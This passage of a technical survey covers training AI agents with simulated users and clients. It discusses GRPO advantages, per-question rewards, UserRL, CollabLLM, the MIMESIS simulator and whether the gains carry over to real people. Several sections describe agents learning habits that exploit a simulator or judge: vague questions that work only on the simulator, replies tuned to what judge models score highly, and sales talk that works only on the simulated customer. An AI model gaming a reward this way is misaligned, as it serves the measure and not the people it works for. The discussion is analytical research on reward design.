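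This way of comparing attempts is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each attempt gets an advantage, A = (R − μ) / σ, where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an agent attempts the audit task four times with a cooperative manager. In two attempts, it asks "Anything else I should know?", hears both values and correctly delivers 65 rows, for a reward of 1. In the other two, it asks nothing and delivers 307 rows, for a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes the vague question more likely. The calculation does not distinguish a good question from one that works only on this simulator.

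If the manager instead answered vague questions with "not really", all four attempts would score 0, and the agent would learn nothing until an attempt happened to include a question about the confidence level or the tolerable error. A strict client therefore avoids rewarding vague questions but can make it harder for the agent to learn to ask specific ones.

### A stricter customer

Deng and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the customer's prompt. The model they trained has 1.7 billion parameters and doesn't do the customer-service work itself. After each tool call by a separate agent, it either asks the customer one question or does nothing. Its reward comes after each question, not at the end of the conversation:

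R = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the text of the customer's true goal, L is the length of G in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. The reward is positive if the question and answer make the true goal easier to predict. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay any difference with a gift card. Asking how she wants to pay earns 0.65 because she reveals the gift card, while asking whether she still wants the exchange earns −0.05.

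Under the ordinary prompt, the customer should reveal information gradually, so a vague question can work. The strict prompt has the customer answer such questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or ask the agent to be more specific. If the agent's question merely repeats placeholder text from its own instructions, the customer should reply "Who are you talking to?", a rule presumably added because the agent had asked such questions.

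The researchers used the strict customer only for training and tested with the ordinary one. Adding the question-asking model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.0%. (The paper gives 27.3%, but its figures for the five agents average 27.0%.) Success rose from 22.8% to 24.2% on retail tasks and from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks, which the model had not trained on. An untrained model with 8 billion parameters asked about twice as many questions and lowered the average from 23.6% to 23.0%.

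Most of the remaining failures had causes other than missing information. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model, and 18.0% when the customer stated everything at the start. Success also depended on the reward used in training. When a judge model rewarded questions for looking good rather than for revealing the goal, the agent succeeded on 8.0% of airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without questions.

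Deng and colleagues don't report test results for a model trained with the ordinary customer, so it isn't clear how much the strict prompt contributed. The strict prompt may also teach an agent to stop asking open questions, because the simulated customer answers them with replies like "No, that's all." Real clients often have a useful answer to "anything else?", especially at the end of a meeting. A client sheet could mark one or two items that the client would mention in reply to an open question and keep the rest for specific questions.

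### Which message earned the reward?

SWEET-RL used a critic with access to the finished product to judge which messages had helped. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded the agent during the conversation, each time it made progress. It used eight environments with simulated users, including τ-bench, travel booking and several guessing games.

Suppose an agent asks the audit manager what the testing is for, which earns no reward, and then uses the answer to ask a well-aimed question about the confidence level, which earns a reward of 1. If each message keeps only its own reward, the first question gets no credit. In the researchers' experience, rewards this sparse quickly made training collapse. Reward-to-go also credits each message with later rewards, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each turn of delay. With γ = 0.8, the first question gets 0.8 and the second gets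 1.

The same discount can apply to the score for a whole conversation. If an agent learns two facts worth 0.5 each in its first two turns, the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If it learns them in turns three and four, the score is about 0.58. Without the discount, both conversations would score 1, so the discount rewards agents that waste less of the client's time.

Qian and colleagues found that how they scored whole conversations mattered more than how they divided credit among messages. They also found that agents soon stopped improving if they didn't imitate good examples before reinforcement learning, much like the audit agent whose attempts all score 0.

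*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reply according to how the conversation turns out. After each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average score over several such continuations. The score combines how well the final product matches a reference with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation is, minus a penalty for length. Asking what tone an article's conclusion should have adds no text to the article, so a reward based only on the immediate reply would undervalue the question. Under this method, the question can score higher than a finished paragraph in the wrong tone.

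When the resulting assistant, based on Llama-3.1-8B, helped simulated users write articles, a judge model rated its interactivity at 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the same base model prompted to ask questions. The articles improved less. Their BLEU score, which measures word sequences shared with reference articles, rose from 35.0 to 36.8. The largest gain was therefore in something close to what the reward measured directly. Training also helped in a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, increasing their satisfaction by 17.6% and reducing the time they spent by 10.4%.

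### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues tested how much the simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with four different simulators, keeping the judges, scoring instructions and training method the same. Every simulator was built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest followed a prompt to play a user with a given goal. Another added a real person's opening message, and a third added a random persona, such as an impatient user. They trained the fourth on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection.

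The table's checklist results come from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. The last column comes from a study with 283 people, who chose between replies from two assistants while writing a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
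|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Prompted model | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Prompted, random persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 50.6% is 46.5% to 54.9%, so people showed no clear preference for the assistant trained with the prompted simulator. The interval for the 58.1% is 54.3% to 61.8%. When people compared the two assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 57.3% of the time. Its advantage is larger on WildBench than with people, possibly because WildBench comes from the same collection as the more realistic simulator's training data.

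A larger model didn't make the prompted simulator a better training partner. Switching the persona version to a newer model with 32 billion parameters raised the checklist score from 57.7% to 59.2%, which was not a significant gain. But the score rose from 60.7% to 64.8% when the simulator trained on real messages grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The benefit also depended on the task. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator scored 12.9 points higher on the checklist in creative writing, and 10.2 points higher in editing, than the one trained with the plain prompted simulator. Their scores in mathematics and coding did not differ significantly. An agent calculating the audit sample might therefore gain less from training with a realistic client than one writing a report for the golf club.

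These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a prompted simulator and still produced an assistant that people liked better. But the two studies used different rewards. CollabLLM's reward compared the product with a reference and penalized length, which could have taught the assistant useful habits even with an unrealistic simulated user. Only Suh and colleagues isolate the effect of the simulator, and they did so for small assistants without tools.

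### Learning to play the user

The simulator trained on real messages follows the method of UserLM, a model that *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) introduced. UserLM learned to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's reply as language models normally do. *Flipping the Dialogue* also reports that better assistants make worse simulated users, much as the User-Sim Index suggested. In its opening example, GPT-4o helps solve a coding problem successfully when another copy of GPT-4o plays the user, but fails when UserLM plays the user and gives the same information less directly.

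A simulated client must do more than write like a user when a task has hidden facts. In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, UserLM revealed more details per turn than people did, and models like it struggled with complex instructions.

In *MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tried to build simulators that write realistic messages and better model what the user wants. They trained simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters in three stages.

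The models first learned to predict people's next messages from 21.2 million examples. This taught them how users write but damaged their reasoning, because the examples contained no reasoning. On one test, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%.

The second stage used 2,155 conversations from ThoughtTrace, in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. After all three stages, its accuracy on the same test was 63.0%.

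In the third stage, the simulator was trained on 23 simulation tasks and a customer-support task designed to teach it 13 difficult behaviours that GPT-5.6 had found in the ThoughtTrace conversations. The right-hand column gives invented examples for the golf-club manager.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Hidden criteria | Rejects a draft for lacking pictures he never asked for |
| Moving goalposts | Asks for a summary once the steps are done, then for a poster |
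| Not answering questions | Asked who the readers are, replies "the usual people" |
| Insisting on the impossible | Keeps asking for live room availability in a printed guide |
| Vague request, then blame | Never mentions a second booking system, then complains it is missing |
| Sudden change of goal | Drops the procedure and asks for a welcome letter |
| Piling on restrictions | Forbids screenshots after the agent has built the guide around them |
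| False premise | Claims the agent has already agreed to redesign the logo |
| Impatience without information | Writes "still wrong" and nothing else |
| Abandonment | Leaves without saying whether the draft will do |
| Self-contradiction | Asks for two pages, then says he always wanted ten |
| Overloading | Requests a procedure, a poster, a quiz and an email at once |
| Belittling | Says a trainee would have finished by now |

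Hidden criteria were the most common, with 285 instances, followed by moving goalposts with 94. This fits the earlier evidence that clients often discover what they want by seeing a draft. The simulator behaved neutrally in a third of the practice conversations so that it wasn't always difficult.

A judge scored how clearly the simulator showed the assigned behaviour (e), whether the timing was right (p), how natural it sounded (n), and whether it kept to the facts and rules of the scenario (c):

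r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

If each score runs from 0 to 1, a simulator that contradicts its scenario but does everything else perfectly still gets 0.9. That would be a poor incentive for a simulated client, because an invented deadline or budget can ruin the deliverable. Anyone training a simulator for professional work should probably give such a conversation no reward.

### How well does MIMESIS match people?

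Phan and colleagues compared an agent's success on τ-bench when people or different language models played the customer. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, 82.4% to 84.4% with three leading general-purpose models, and about 48% with two small models that had not been trained to act as users. With MIMESIS and the other purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with people. MIMESIS-9B had the lowest calibration error, 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5.

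The human and simulated results in this comparison may come from different agents. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the 63.6% success rate they give for people is exactly what Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured with an older agent, GPT-5.2. The human calibration error, 0.081, is also identical, and Phan and colleagues describe no new human study. If the human results come from the older agent, some of the gap between people and the leading models is due to the newer agent being better, not to the simulated customers being easier. MIMESIS might then look well calibrated because it makes the tasks harder than people do, which would cancel out the improvement in the agent.

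One retail conversation shows how this could happen. The customer guards his privacy and wants to exchange a lamp. The person playing him asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave both. GPT-5.5, playing the same customer, gave them immediately. MIMESIS-9B, in the same role, kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer, so the agent couldn't make the exchange. In training, an episode like the one with MIMESIS-9B would penalize the agent whatever it said.

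### What the agents gained

Phan and colleagues then trained an agent, Qwen3-8B, in five of UserRL's environments and tested it in all eight. A run of 100 steps took 51,200 conversations. SimulatorArena spent $6.50 on each document-writing conversation with a person. At that rate, holding the run's conversations with people would have cost about $333,000, so training with people alone is rarely practical.

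The experiment compared three versions of the training. One used GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, and another used MIMESIS-9B. In the third, a coaching model also read the simulator's private thoughts and next message, then wrote a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent read this note, and the training gave extra weight to the words in the agent's original reply that the note made the copy more likely to produce. The finished agent receives no notes or private thoughts.

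In tests with nine other models playing the users, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5. Coaching raised the score further with all nine. The published results, averaged over the nine test users, show where the gains came from. An asterisk marks an environment the agent had not trained in.

| Environment | Test tasks | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | MIMESIS and coaching |
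|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 471 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| Customer service (τ-bench) | 165 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Web search* | 125 | 46.2 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Working out a number rule | 78 | 6.3 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Solving a riddle | 48 | 26.8 | 26.8 | 31.3 |
| Persuasion | 42 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind* | 41 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 61.8 |
| Finding out what the user intends* | 40 | 164.9 | 192.9 | 185.0 |
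| Average, weighted by tasks | 1,010 | 26.1 | 29.5 | 31.1 |

Some environments add up several rewards, so a score can exceed 100. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from MIMESIS comes from the number rule and from finding out what the user intends. The gain in finding out what the user intends is encouraging for professional work, because the agent has to ask clarifying questions and had never trained on those tasks. But in customer service, where MIMESIS's realism is best documented, the gain was only about 1.4 points, and coaching removed most of it.

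The persuasion scores include zeros caused by a simulator failure. Claude Opus 5 declined to play the user in all 672 recorded turns, and the environment gave every agent a zero. The researchers warn that these zeros measure nothing about the agents. The same failure during training would waste the agent's attempts.

### Do gains with simulators carry over to people?

Phan and colleagues state that they have not tested whether their agents do better with people. Success with nine unfamiliar simulators is better evidence that they would than success with the training simulator alone, because it rules out habits that work on only one model. The agents may still have learned habits that work on language models but not on people.

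In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with the plain prompted simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Its scores also rose by about 12 points with each of two simulators that were trained on real users' messages and not used in its training. Yet people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time. The judge models that scored these conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that those models score highly. This problem is less likely in most of UserRL's environments, which score success by fixed rules. The tests with simulators did correctly predict which training simulator would produce the better assistant for people, so they may be more useful for comparing training simulators than for measuring improvement.

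Qian and colleagues report that their trained agents could do better with real users than with simulated ones, because people naturally offered guidance. This differs from the τ-bench results, perhaps because people playing a guessing game like to give hints, while customers have no reason to.

The nearest example from paid work is a sales agent at the Chinese company Meituan. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained it with a simulator based on real sales conversations. They rewarded each message for avoiding repetition and staying near a target length, and each conversation for making a sale within the rules. They put the two kinds of reward on the same scale before adding them, so that the larger reward for a sale didn't overwhelm the smaller ones. The agent made a sale in 24.4% of conversations, compared with 22.9% for an agent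 trained with ordinary GRPO.

Those sales were simulated, with a language model deciding whether the customer wanted to buy. Yang and colleagues argue that the gain should carry over to real sales because simulated and real sales rates had a correlation of 0.97 across 50 combinations of products and customer types. This is good evidence that the simulator predicts which products sell, but weaker evidence that a newly trained agent will sell more to real customers. Training can lead the agent to use sales talk that works on the simulator but that real customers had not heard when the researchers measured the correlation.

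None of these studies trained an agent on professional deliverables and then tested it with the people who needed the work. HiL-Bench's trained model did better on finished code and database queries, but the replies it received came from stored answers. The writing tasks in the studies by Wu and colleagues and Suh and colleagues come closest, though the participants wrote short pieces for a study rather than documents they needed for work.

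A proper test would be expensive partly because each real client could work with only one agent. Once an agent has asked the golf-club manager about pictures, he will mention them to the next agent unprompted. If clients accepted 50% of one agent's reports and 58% of another's, a study would need about 600 clients per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 90 clients per agent, it could reliably detect only a gap as large as 50% versus 70%.
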